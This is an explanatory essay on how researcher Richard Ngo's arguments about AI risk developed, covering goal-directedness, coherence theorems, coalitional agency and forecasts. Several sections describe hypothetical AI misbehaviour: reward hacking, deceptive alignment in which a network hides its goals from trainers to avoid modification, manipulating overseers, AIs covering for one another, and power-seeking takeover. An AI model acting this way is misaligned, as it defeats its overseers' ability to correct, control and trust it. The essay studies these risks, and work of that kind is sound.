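# How Richard Ngo's Views on AI Risk Changed, 2018–2025

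## Ngo's original case for AI risk, 2018–2022

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and writer known for trying to spell out why advanced AI might endanger humanity. He worked at the AI company DeepMind from 2018, began a PhD in 2020, and in 2021 joined OpenAI, the maker of the GPT language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a book review* places him on OpenAI's Futures team. He was on OpenAI's governance team by April 2023, when Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* reprinted one of his comments. He resigned in November 2024 and has worked independently since.

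Ngo publishes essays on his blog, Thinking Complete, and has cross-posted many of them to three discussion sites: LessWrong, which grew out of an interest in human rationality; the Alignment Forum, for technical safety researchers; and the EA Forum, for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. His 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*, for example, ran as a series on LessWrong. In the comment threads on these sites, Ngo sometimes admitted more doubt than he did in the posts.

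Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks, such as running a company, writing software or devising a scientific theory. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Researchers contrast it with capabilities research, which makes systems more able whatever their goals. Goal-directedness is how much a system plans and acts to bring about particular outcomes. A calculator has none. A satellite navigator has a little, since it chooses routes by their results and changes them when traffic builds up. A person who saves for thirty years to buy a house has a lot. Much of Ngo's case for AI risk depends on how goal-directed AGI will be and how far into the future its goals will reach.

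### Six arguments in 2019

After returning from a conference on beneficial AGI in January 2019, Ngo was struck by how little the attendees' reasons for worrying had in common. He had thought they were all parts of one idea. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, which he posted to Thinking Complete that month, lists six separate arguments, any one of which a person could accept while rejecting the other five.

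1. A superintelligent AI will behave as an expected utility maximiser, an idealised agent that scores every outcome with one number and picks the action with the highest average score. Nobody can write down a score that captures human values, and an AI that pursues any other score hard enough will seize control.
2. Even with a perfect description of the right goal, nobody knows how to make an AI that tries to achieve it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes and got creatures who want other things.
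3. Companies may build what the researcher Paul Christiano calls prosaic AGI, using roughly known methods and no new understanding of intelligence. Such systems will come to run the economy, and competition will punish anyone who slows down to align them.
4. No human, and no existing institution, could hold absolute power over very long periods and reliably use it well, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values is not safe either.
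5. People could misuse even a perfectly obedient AI, or lose control of a project they had handed to it.
6. AGI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the stronger version it will make humans the "second most intelligent species" on the planet, and the most intelligent one will control the future unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

Ngo's list already included political worries like those in his 2025 writing, though he said he did not necessarily endorse the arguments he listed. Under misuse, he imagined automated surveillance and enforcement making a totalitarian state unshakeable. Under the fourth argument, he mentioned the corrupting effect of power, but he thought a subtler version was stronger: human values make sense in ordinary life but stop making sense in extreme conditions, such as running one person's brain for a billion years.

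Ngo was bothered that there were six arguments for one conclusion, because weak arguments are easy to make up. He wrote that if a field keeps its conclusions while the reasons for them change, that is a warning sign of motivated cognition, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. He also offered a counterpoint, an analogy he credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, somebody could have feared deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political upheaval, and campaigners might have disagreed about which mattered while being right to worry. The analogy shows that a danger can be real even when the reasons given for it are muddled, but it does not show whether AI risk is such a case or a product of motivated cognition, and Ngo did not claim that it did. He concluded that people in AI safety were still confused about the problem they were trying to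 solve, and asked them to write their assumptions down.

### The second species argument

*AGI safety from first principles*, published in September 2020, was his own attempt to do so. In the introduction, Ngo wrote that he was dissatisfied with existing arguments because the early ones had little to do with modern machine learning and the later ones were short and scattered. He had meant to summarise other people's views, but the report, at about 15,000 words, represented mostly his own. He chose the strong form of the last of the six arguments from 2019 and named it the second species argument: AIs more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with ours, could take control of the future. He broke it into four premises and argued that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four will come true.

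The first premise is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. Ngo used "intelligence" to mean skill at using general cognitive abilities to understand the world. He expected progress from human-level intelligence to far beyond it to involve many AGIs working together. They can copy themselves, learn from one another as humans do through culture, and help design their successors.

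According to the second premise, these AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals.

The third is that those goals will be misaligned by default, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are crude. Ngo asked readers to think of an objective function, the score that a training algorithm increases, as a tool for shaping a system's motives rather than a statement of what the finished system will want. The tool may shape those motives badly, since an AI can score well in training because of a motive nobody intended.

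The last premise is that misaligned AIs of this kind would gain control of humanity's future through better technology and coordination. Ngo said this would depend on how fast AI develops, how well people can see inside the systems, how tightly they constrain those systems in use, and whether governments and companies cooperate.

*Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* preserves some of Ngo's exchange with reviewers of a draft. One reviewer questioned whether early safety work could have lasting effects. The reviewer argued that changing a system's goals matters enormously if a fast transition leaves that system in charge, but that the effects of altering the first generation of AIs are much harder to predict if many generations gradually come to make up most of the economy. Ngo agreed that he probably owed readers an argument on this point. The objection is to the remedy rather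 than the claim of danger, so a person could accept all four premises and still doubt that alignment research in 2020 was worth doing.

### Goals that outgrow their training

Ngo was least confident of the second premise, and he departed furthest from earlier writers on it. The first argument on the 2019 list held that a sufficiently rational agent maximises expected utility and that a powerful maximiser is dangerous, so it needed almost no separate argument for large-scale goals. Ngo had already noted in 2019 that Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah disputed the relevance of expected utility maximisation, and he dropped the idea in the chapter on goals and agency in *AGI safety from first principles*. He wrote that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematics of utility is elegant but so broad that practically any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function. For example, a machine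 that twitches at random maximises a function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches. Knowing that a future AI will maximise some utility function is therefore not enough to predict whether it will seize power.

He replaced it with a list of six abilities, each a matter of degree. A highly goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects (self-awareness). It considers long sequences of actions (planning), judges them by their outcomes (consequentialism), and cares about outcomes far away in space and time (scale). It is unified behind the plan it thinks best (coherence), and it adapts that plan when circumstances change. Ngo returned to coherence in his later proposal of coalitional agency, which models an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. An AI might score high on some of these abilities and low on others. For example,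 a system that only answers questions could be brilliant without planning.

Ngo thought an AI would develop these six capabilities only if its training selected for them. He could imagine language models that answered questions no human could answer but had none of the six. Still, he expected training to select for them, for two reasons. An agent learning in a rich simulated world, especially one full of competitors, does better if it thinks ahead. Developers will also want agents, because an AI that can work out for itself how to reach a goal is more useful than one that cannot. This second prediction has held up well. By 2023 developers were turning language models into autonomous agents, and such agents are now ordinary products.

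That explains why an AI would have goals, but not why those goals would be large in scale. Training tasks are short and small compared with the world, as Ngo admitted, so no training process selects directly for ambitions that span decades. Those ambitions have to come from generalisation. An agent frames its goals in whatever concepts it has, and those concepts can also apply at scales larger than its training tasks. An AI rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might learn the goal of amassing as many resources as possible, and one trained to beat rivals in a small arena might keep trying to beat them in a larger one. Humans are the precedent. They evolved in small groups, with no selection for caring about distant centuries, yet some now devote their lives to the distant future.

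In the comments under the chapter, one reader questioned this step, suggesting that even a modest goal gives a system reason to seek influence. The reader cited a standard example in which an AI, asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), gathers power in order to get the answer. Ngo answered that the example skips over what it means to "give" an AI a goal. If trainers reward an AI whenever it solves a maths problem, and it never has the chance to acquire resources, its rewards fit the goal of solving maths problems by any means possible and the goal of solving them by thinking about them equally well. An AI with the second goal would have no need for the world's resources.

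The reader objected that humans were never trained to launch rockets either, yet they did. Ngo replied that a person who wants a coffee could order ten, to be slightly surer of getting at least one. Most people would not, partly to save money but also because they are thinking "get a coffee" and it does not occur to them to maximise the probability of getting one. Some people treat everything they want this way, and Ngo suggested that an AI could too. He said he was "pretty uncertain" whether training would produce bounded or maximising goals by default, but he thought bounded goals were more natural for a job like managing a particular factory.

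This is a large concession, because if ordinary jobs naturally produce bounded goals, the second premise needs some other reason to expect AIs to develop broader ones. The best reason in the chapter is that developers will want AIs that can act as chief executives over years. Ngo also described another route to a dangerous outcome. He observed that humanity took over the world without anyone planning it over centuries, through a great many people each trying to extend their own influence a little. A population of AIs with moderate ambitions might do the same. This argument is separate from the second premise, and he developed it much less.

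Another reader connected the gap to an objection by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, and Ngo liked the connection. Garfinkel argued that the classic arguments establish that most *possible* agents with large-scale goals would behave badly, but not that anyone is likely to build one of those agents.

### From reward to deception

In 2021 Ngo debated the difficulty of alignment with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, and wrote up his own position in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. The following March he discussed the report again with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). His next full statement of the case, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), came out that August. It describes one imagined training run rather than arguing from abstract principles. In this run, a neural network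 learns to predict text and images, then learns by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards for good results) to do many kinds of work through a computer. Human ratings and automatic checks supply the rewards, and training continues until the network matches people at most of the tasks.

Early in the run, the network picks up a mixture of goals. Some are goals its trainers meant to reward, such as honesty. Others merely tend to coincide with reward, such as producing answers that sound right, or are useful in almost any situation, such as making money. Ngo had a real example of rewards going wrong from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. Human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. At this stage, people can still catch and penalise most such tricks.

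The problem starts with situational awareness, an AI's ability to apply what it knows about the world to its own position, such as the fact that it is a neural network in training or that its raters have particular blind spots. Suppose the raters prefer a fabricated answer to a true one in one case out of a hundred. An honest network loses reward in that case, while a network that aims at the reward itself does not, so each round of training slightly favours the second network. A network with some long-term goal of its own will also collect the full reward, because looking trustworthy now gets it deployed later and keeps training from changing its goals. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. If trainers see less deception as training proceeds, they can't tell from the network's behaviour whether it has become more honest or more careful about getting caught.

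In the final phase, the AIs work too fast and on problems too strange for people to supervise them, and they may cover for one another. Their behaviour then depends on how their goals generalise. Ngo relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis that survival, resources and better technology help with almost any large-scale goal. AIs with very different aims would therefore all have reason to take power from humans. Ngo doubted that good goals would generalise as well as bad ones. An AI taught to obey could learn to manipulate people into giving convenient orders. An AI that cared directly about human welfare but was not obedient would have no reason to let anyone correct its mistakes about what welfare is.

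The main addition is the route from reward to deception, which is more convincing than anything in the 2020 report because Ngo gives a mechanism for each step. The last phase is less of an advance. In the comment thread, Ngo had thought bounded goals natural for many tasks. By August 2022 he saw "little reason" to expect goals to stay within small-scale bounds as AGIs became smarter, since high-level goals often have no natural stopping point and many researchers want systems that generalise as far as possible. That may be right, but a person ordering one coffee also has high-level concepts, and Ngo did not return to that case. His argument about obedience also takes the form that Garfinkel had criticised. Ngo wrote that almost all the ways of generalising "obey humans" leave some kind of manipulation open, but counting possibilities does not support a forecast without some account of which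 ones training favours. In a footnote, he acknowledged that his arguments rested on implicit assumptions about simplicity.

Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined Ngo as co-authors, and most of what the three added after 2022 concerns the middle of the story. In the first version, Ngo's only example was GPT-3. When told that a conspiracy theorist would mark its answer, it chose the answer that people never landed on the Moon, but it became incoherent when he pressed it for details about manipulation. In the May 2025 version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann report tests on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It correctly answered 85% of a set of two-choice questions about itself, such as whether human feedback changes its weights. They also showed it the openings of ten CNN articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data. It got all ten right, which random guessing would do about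 once in a thousand tries. With the dates removed, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers.

An AI that intends to behave well only during training needs to recognise training, so the second test is well chosen. But it is a pilot with ten articles, and the three authors concede that OpenAI may have supplied the cutoff date in a hidden prompt. The test shows that a 2023 model could sort old text from new, but it provides no evidence that GPT-4 wanted to use the skill against anyone.

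The newer references include a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, and the "sleeper agents" experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. Sycophancy resembles the goal of sounding right that Ngo had described for the early phase. Hubinger's team deliberately trained models to be deceptive and found that safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This supports the claim that deception, once present, is hard to train away. Ngo's argument depends on ordinary training producing deception, and the experiment did not show whether it would. The three authors note that their coverage of work after 2022 is limited, and that many of their concepts remain abstract and informal.

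### How likely did Ngo think it was?

These texts are good evidence of what Ngo thought worth defending, and when, but much poorer evidence of how probable he thought a catastrophe was. In 2020 he wrote of a "significant chance". The August 2022 summary says AGIs will "likely" pursue very undesirable goals unless people take substantial action, while the conclusion of the three-author version says only that they "may" learn to. These differences could mean that Ngo became more worried and then less. They could equally reflect different audiences and, in the last case, the need to satisfy two co-authors and an academic referee. In the comment that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he said he wrote the paper to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as "a credible scientific hypothesis". An author could have that aim with almost any non-negligible level of confidence in the hypothesis.

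The nearest thing to an estimate is a ranking. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo wrote that he was most confident of the first premise (superior intelligence), then of the fourth (loss of control), the third (misalignment) and the second (large-scale goals), in each case supposing the earlier premises true. The chance of the whole argument is the product of those four probabilities:

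P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Ngo did not give a probability for any of the four premises. If the smallest of the four factors is *p*, their product lies between *p*⁴ and *p*. Under his ranking, the total could be anywhere from about 6% to 50% if the second premise is 50% likely, and would be at least about 66% if it is 90% likely.

He did not dwell on the number because he thought people could disagree about it and still agree on what to do. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that if a message from space announced that aliens would land within the century, humanity should prepare, even if it was unsure whether the message was genuine or the aliens were hostile. But in a footnote he warned against taking this reasoning too far, for instance by claiming that AI safety would remain a major priority even if the probability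 of catastrophe were much less than 1%. He wrote that most safety researchers thought the probability was much higher, and that if it really were so low, there were probably confusions in the arguments that needed clearing up first.

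## Theories of agency, from doubt to advocacy

Ngo had doubted since 2018 that a simple theory could capture intelligence, and he left expected utility out of his 2020 case for AI risk. By 2026 he was looking for such a theory himself and wanted others to join him. He was working in agent foundations, a field that seeks a general mathematical theory of agents and developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. By his own account he was fairly dismissive of the field for his first five years in AI safety, and he took it up around 2024 without a strong background in mathematics.

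### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Ngo described a mindset he called "realism about rationality," which he saw at MIRI and among many readers of LessWrong. He explained it by contrasting momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one line and prove theorems about it, but biologists cannot do the same for fitness, because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness.

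He listed some ideas that come naturally to a realist: that there is an ideal decision theory, that AGI will very likely be an agent, that morality resembles mathematics, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they do no visible harm. He did not say that all of these were false, but he denied that researchers should expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence. An important reason was that the intelligence people can examine, in animals, humans and neural networks, is messy.

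Ngo also recounted an argument with a friend, who thought a contradiction in someone's values would wreck their thinking if they became vastly more intelligent. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind might still be as oddly modular as a human one. In 2020 he restated the disagreement more clearly, as one about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AGIs they have reason to worry about.

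### The coherence argument

Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) attacks a particular argument for treating advanced AI as an ideal agent. Yudkowsky's argument starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
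- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third prize into both.

An agent that obeys all four acts as an expected utility maximiser. With *u*(*o*) as its score for outcome *o*, its average score for a lottery is

EU = Σ *p*(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory can give something up and get nothing in return. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. Yudkowsky inferred that strong enough optimisation would remove any such mistake that humans could predict, so a highly optimised agent would look to us like an expected utility maximiser.

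Ngo accepted the theorem but denied that it supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. The axioms constrain hypothetical preferences at one moment, while the conclusion is about an agent's observable behavior over time. Applying the axioms to that behavior requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

Suppose an outcome is the state of the world at an instant. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller is back at the start and $150 poorer, but is also older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. No axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about those differences, so the trip need not be incoherent. This definition also rules out sensible goals. If a writer wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years, the state of the world at any single instant doesn't contain enough information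 to determine whether the writer succeeded.

If an outcome is instead a whole history of the universe, the writer's goal makes sense. But the traveller also counts as coherent, as someone who prefers histories that contain round trips. The randomly twitching machine in Ngo's 2020 report counts as coherent too.

Ngo concluded that people should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead use the looser idea of goal-directedness, which he later built into the 2020 report. He afterwards added a note to the essay saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by its overall argument.

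In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) objected to this reasoning and counted Ngo among its supporters. The essay, published by the research group AI Impacts, describes three ways incoherence could matter in practice. An agent has an incentive to reform its own incoherent preferences, designers have an incentive to make agents more coherent and selection processes push in the same direction, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. I find this more persuasive than Yudkowsky's version because it requires only some pressure towards coherence. Whichever definition one adopts, the traveller has lost $150 that a rival who stayed at home still has.

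Without calling such claims false, Ngo said he didn't know what it meant for a real creature to become an expected utility maximiser. He doubted that anyone else did, since cognitive science can so far identify preferences only by inferring them from behaviour. That is a fair objection to a precise prediction, but a weak one to the vaguer worry that competition favours agents that pursue their goals consistently.

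He was still cautious when he spoke to Filan in March 2022. He called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that people roughly know what it is but don't understand in detail how it works. On this view a theory could still come later, but one remark is too little evidence that he had changed his mind.

### From many values to one

In 2023 and 2024 Ngo proposed another way an AI might become single-minded, which he called value systematization. As an agent learns, he suggested, it comes to treat many separate values as instances of a few simpler ones. The simpler values agree with the original ones in ordinary cases but depart from them in unusual cases. For example, a person who values honesty, kindness and keeping promises might decide that all three matter because they make people happier. That person then has a reason to lie when a lie would make people happier.

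An AI could go wrong in the same way even if its training had initially given it decent values. *Coalitional agency*, which Ngo posted in 2024, summarises his view that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs could become more and more systematic until they converged on squiggle-maximisation, the field's term for filling the universe with some simple pattern that humans find worthless. The pressure towards systematic goals comes from learning better concepts, so it does not depend on the coherence theorems he had criticised in 2019.

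But under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, an agent also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, just as it has a reason to gather resources. Ngo thought it impossible to preserve goals perfectly, giving the example of a medieval believer whose highest aim is to get to heaven. If the believer grows smarter and concludes that heaven and souls do not exist, keeping the goal exactly as it was would mean reasoning through ever stranger hypotheticals in which they do. It would be more sensible to drop or adapt the goal.

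He proposed treating this conflict as a negotiation in which an agent's goals act like subagents that protect their own interests and bargain with a higher-level goal of making everything systematic. Outside incentives affect each side's bargaining power but don't decide the result. Squiggle-maximisation is the extreme case, in which the wish for simplicity has unlimited bargaining power.

In less extreme cases, early goals might still influence the agent as it becomes more capable, much as an adult honours some childhood wishes. Ngo hoped that AIs would treat humans similarly, since this would require little of them, though he warned against wishful thinking. He also suggested that a subagent that shared human aims could gain influence just by being able to warn people about the others.

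Ngo was less sure what would make an agent keep these bargains, since a later, wiser version of the agent will often want to break commitments made by a foolish earlier one. He suggested that an agent that betrays its past selves has no reason to expect loyalty from its future selves, but he left open whether this is enough. He called the idea speculative and vague, and one reader complained that he had not explained what he meant by a goal.

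### A scale-free theory

In March 2025 Ngo set out a more ambitious version. He wanted one mathematical framework for both how an agent understands the world and how it acts on it. The framework should also be scale-free, so that the same principles apply to the parts of a mind as to a person, a company, a country or a civilisation. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he concluded from this that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

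Ngo started from two existing theories, one of which was expected utility maximisation. He thought it worked well for one-off choices from a fixed menu, and for games and bargaining between agents, but less well for an agent that keeps learning. The theory separates beliefs from goals, but a learner builds both from the same concepts, so both change when the concepts do. Agents also act on habits they picked up by trial and error, often without knowing why those habits work.

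Active inference, which comes from neuroscience, does not separate beliefs from goals. It models the brain as layers that each predict the activity of the layer below. When a prediction conflicts with sensory input, the brain can either revise the prediction or act to make it true. A goal is a prediction so rigid that acting is easier than giving it up. Expected utility maximisation is a special case of active inference. If an agent's goals are a probability distribution *p* over outcomes, and the utility of each outcome *o* is log *p*(*o*), then the agent maximises expected utility (leaving aside the value of gathering information).

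As far as Ngo understood active inference, it could not describe two goals competing and bargaining inside one mind. He proposed coalitional agency to fill that gap. In this view, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent consists of smaller ones. Marvin Minsky had proposed a mind of this kind in *The Society of Mind* in 1986, and Ngo hoped to turn the idea into a formal theory.

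He first asked what happens when several expected utility maximisers merge. The economist John Harsanyi had proved that, under reasonable-looking assumptions, a merged maximiser must maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. Ngo's example is Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. If Alice's weight is *w* and her share of the cake is *x*, the merged agent maximises

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

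When *w* is above one half, Alice gets all the cake, and when it is below one half, Bob does. At exactly one half the agent is indifferent, so the smallest bribe could decide who gets the cake. Alice and Bob might think it fairer to toss a coin, but under the independence axiom a maximiser cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, rejects the axiom for similar reasons, and Ngo found his arguments persuasive.

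Another difficulty is that the merged agent has to find out what its members want, and they can lie. In an example that is not Ngo's, subagents P and Q rate three options from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. P's true ratings of A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, and Q's are 1, 6 and 10.

| Reports | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Result | True value to P | True value to Q |
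|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 11 | 12 | 10 | B | 6 | 6 |
| P reports 0 for B | 11 | 6 | 10 | A | 10 | 1 |
| P reports 10, 0, 0 and Q reports 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | A or C, even chance | 5 | 5.5 |

P gains by lying if Q is honest. If both exaggerate, they lose the compromise and each expects less than the 6 that honesty would have given them. Adding up ratings therefore works only for an observer who already knows the true ones. For this reason, Ngo wanted coalitions to use incentive-compatible procedures, under which each member does best by following the rules honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece.

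For disagreements about values, Ngo favoured a voting system in which each subagent names an option and the agent draws one ballot at random. Without side deals, no subagent gains by naming anything but its favourite. In this example, P names A and Q names C, so they are back to expecting 5 and 5.5. Both would do better by agreeing to vote for B, and Ngo counted this pressure towards compromise among the system's notable features. But if Q keeps the agreement and P votes for A, P has an even chance of 10 or 6 and expects 8. Q has the same incentive to break the agreement. The voting system therefore reaches the compromise only if the subagents can make binding promises, the problem *Coalitional agency* left open.

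Ngo also worked from the other direction, starting with an active inference agent and changing the rules for how its subagents interact. They would bet on facts in an internal prediction market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He conjectured that maximisers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often converge on something like this arrangement. The market prices would serve as the agent's beliefs, and the vote results as its goals.

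The conjecture matters because a voting rule alone has no beliefs or goals, so it is not obviously an agent. *Hierarchical Agency*, which separately calls for a scale-free theory, rejects any formalism in which agents vote and produce a contract instead of another agent. Without the conjecture, that objection would apply to Ngo's coalitions.

Many parts of the theory are ideas that other people had already defined exactly: Harsanyi's theorem, random ballots, and Garrabrant's model of reasoning as a market. Ngo only sketched the connections between them. He defined a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, but set no fixed standard of consistency. He pointed to bargaining theory for how subagents should choose a procedure, but did not work out the answer, and he said he was confused about how active inference selects plans. One commenter doubted that a scale-free theory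 could predict the things people care about, such as how millions of humans manage to build a country. The post is good evidence of what Ngo considered promising in 2025, but it does not show that the theory works.

### The case for agent foundations

Ngo later commented on the 2018 essay that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised. He thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. In 2026 he defended this view in the comments on his retrospective essays about the alignment field.

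One reader suggested that intelligence is too complicated for theories like those in physics, and that studying human minds would be more useful. Ngo asked whether the reader would have expected anything as simple as F = ma before Newton, or evolution before Darwin, and he made the same point about Turing's account of computation and expected utility theory. People struggle to tell a messy subject from one they don't yet understand, and he thought betting on messiness had turned out badly in many fields, though not all.

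Ngo's examples are all successes, which makes them weak evidence about a field that has not had a comparable breakthrough. Darwin is also an awkward choice, because in 2018 Ngo himself used evolutionary fitness as an example of something hard to capture in a formula. The theory of evolution is simple, yet biologists still can't write an equation for the fitness of a particular animal. A theory of agency could be just as elegant and still not let researchers predict whether a particular neural network will deceive its trainers.

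Other readers asked why such a theory would help alignment more than capabilities. One pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's work arguably gave AI researchers a meaningful concept of reward, and so may have sped up reinforcement learning. Ngo said he had intuitions that agent foundations favours alignment much more than other research does, but conceded that his argument had a deep gap he still had to fill. This objection is the most damaging because his retrospective criticises other alignment researchers for advancing capabilities.

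An early contributor to agent foundations doubted that it had much to do with the AIs that companies are now building, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of maths and philosophy. Ngo answers this doubt best in his 2026 essay *What just happened?*. Christiano had presented work on aligning prosaic AGI as an alternative to understanding intelligence. Ngo replied that even if a company built a neural-network AGI without understanding intelligence, alignment researchers could use such an understanding to align it. Building and aligning overlap, so the theory could guide alignment techniques throughout development.

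Elsewhere he outlined a plan that begins with the theory and moves on to monitoring an AI's subagents for lies and other anomalies. He accepted that this would not be fully reliable, since low-level subagents might combine to produce behaviour that the high-level ones gave no sign of. He also said he would work on the theory even if he expected the later steps to fail. His answer establishes that agent foundations could apply to neural networks, but the plan still depends on somebody finding subagents inside such a network.

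In 2018 Ngo doubted that researchers should expect a simple theory of intelligence, and he now thinks they should. His view of what minds are like has changed much less. In 2018 he defended the possibility of a very intelligent mind that was still modular and full of contradictions, and coalitional agency is an attempt to describe such a mind mathematically. He still rejects the single expected utility maximiser as a general model, although he now wants to explain it as a special case.

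## Forecasts of AI progress and how they have fared

Ngo has often said how he expects AI to develop, but he has seldom given dates. The main exceptions are a list of predictions for the end of 2025 and a rough growth rate, both from 2023. Most of his other forecasts are about the order in which AIs will gain abilities, or how suddenly. These have no deadline by which they can be judged wrong, though events can make them more or less plausible.

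### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

During his debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo observed that AIs had mastered chess, Go and the video game StarCraft, and could predict the shapes of proteins, despite being far less general than people had thought these tasks would require. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

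Ngo thought Yudkowsky disagreed, but Yudkowsky commented in the margin that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He did not accept the same for designing nanomachines, which he considered a different order of problem because an AI that could do it might decide humanity's future. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof fits what Ngo expected of theorem-proving, but Yudkowsky had also allowed for it, so it isn't evidence for Ngo's view over his.

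The deeper dispute was over whether an AI can be that capable without pursuing large-scale goals. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that only produces plans becomes an agent once somebody connects its output to a motor, so its thinking can hardly differ much from an agent's. Ngo told Filan in 2022 that he accepted much of this. An intelligent system has to reason about intermediate steps, and an aligned one has to do so without treating humans as one of those steps. He agreed that this exception becomes harder to maintain as intelligence grows, but he doubted that an argument about arbitrarily intelligent systems applied to AIs only somewhat better than humans. People evolved to gather resources, expand and fight, but not to do mathematics, so AIs might surpass them at research well before surpassing them at seizing power.

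To tell the two views apart, researchers would need an AI that could do the kind of science Yudkowsky considered dangerous but had trained only on bounded tasks. They could offer it money, computing power or freedom from oversight that its task did not require. If such AIs usually took the offer, however developers had trained them, that would support Yudkowsky's view. If they usually ignored it, that would support Ngo's, but less strongly, because the AIs might have recognised the test.

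Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how abruptly general intelligence would appear. As Ngo understood him, Yudkowsky believed that a system needs a sharp change in how it thinks before it can reason reliably about new subjects, and that such a change happened between chimpanzees and humans. Ngo replied that the two species' brains are too similar, and diverged too recently, for that to have happened. He attributed the difference in their abilities mainly to culture, which rewarded humans for applying their intelligence to technology. Because AIs learn from human culture from the start, he argued, they have no comparable jump ahead of them. Ngo admitted that the success of the GPT models had shaped his view, and that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before them.

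Most of Ngo's probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning. He thought that danger was a long way off, because feedback on long real-world projects arrives slowly and rich simulated worlds are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that building such worlds would delay anyone for long. Ngo's point about feedback has held up so far. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026; METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

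Ngo also thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He set no deadline and no measure of effort, so nobody can score this forecast.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

When Filan asked in March 2022 when AGI would arrive, Ngo said he had no strong views and largely deferred to a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. He remembered its median as about 2045 or 2050. He mentioned that about two years before they flew, the Wright brothers had thought flight was fifty years away, but also that people had once expected far too much of rockets and nuclear power. These examples mostly made him uncertain.

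He was more definite about the order of events. He expected AIs to beat people at a wide range of five-minute or one-hour tasks, and possibly day-long ones, before any could do work that takes six months, such as starting a company. He thought each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the last. He also expected a noticeable build-up to AGI, though he couldn't say whether it would last more than a couple of years.

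*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, which Ngo posted in 2023, turns this into a definition. Ngo picks a length of time, *t*, and calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts may spend no longer than *t* on each one. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions. A one-hour AGI sits exams and diagnoses patients, and a one-month AGI founds companies and writes operating systems. A one-year AGI beats humans at basically everything, since people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts. Ngo imagined a superintelligence as a system that could outdo all eight billion humans working together for a year.

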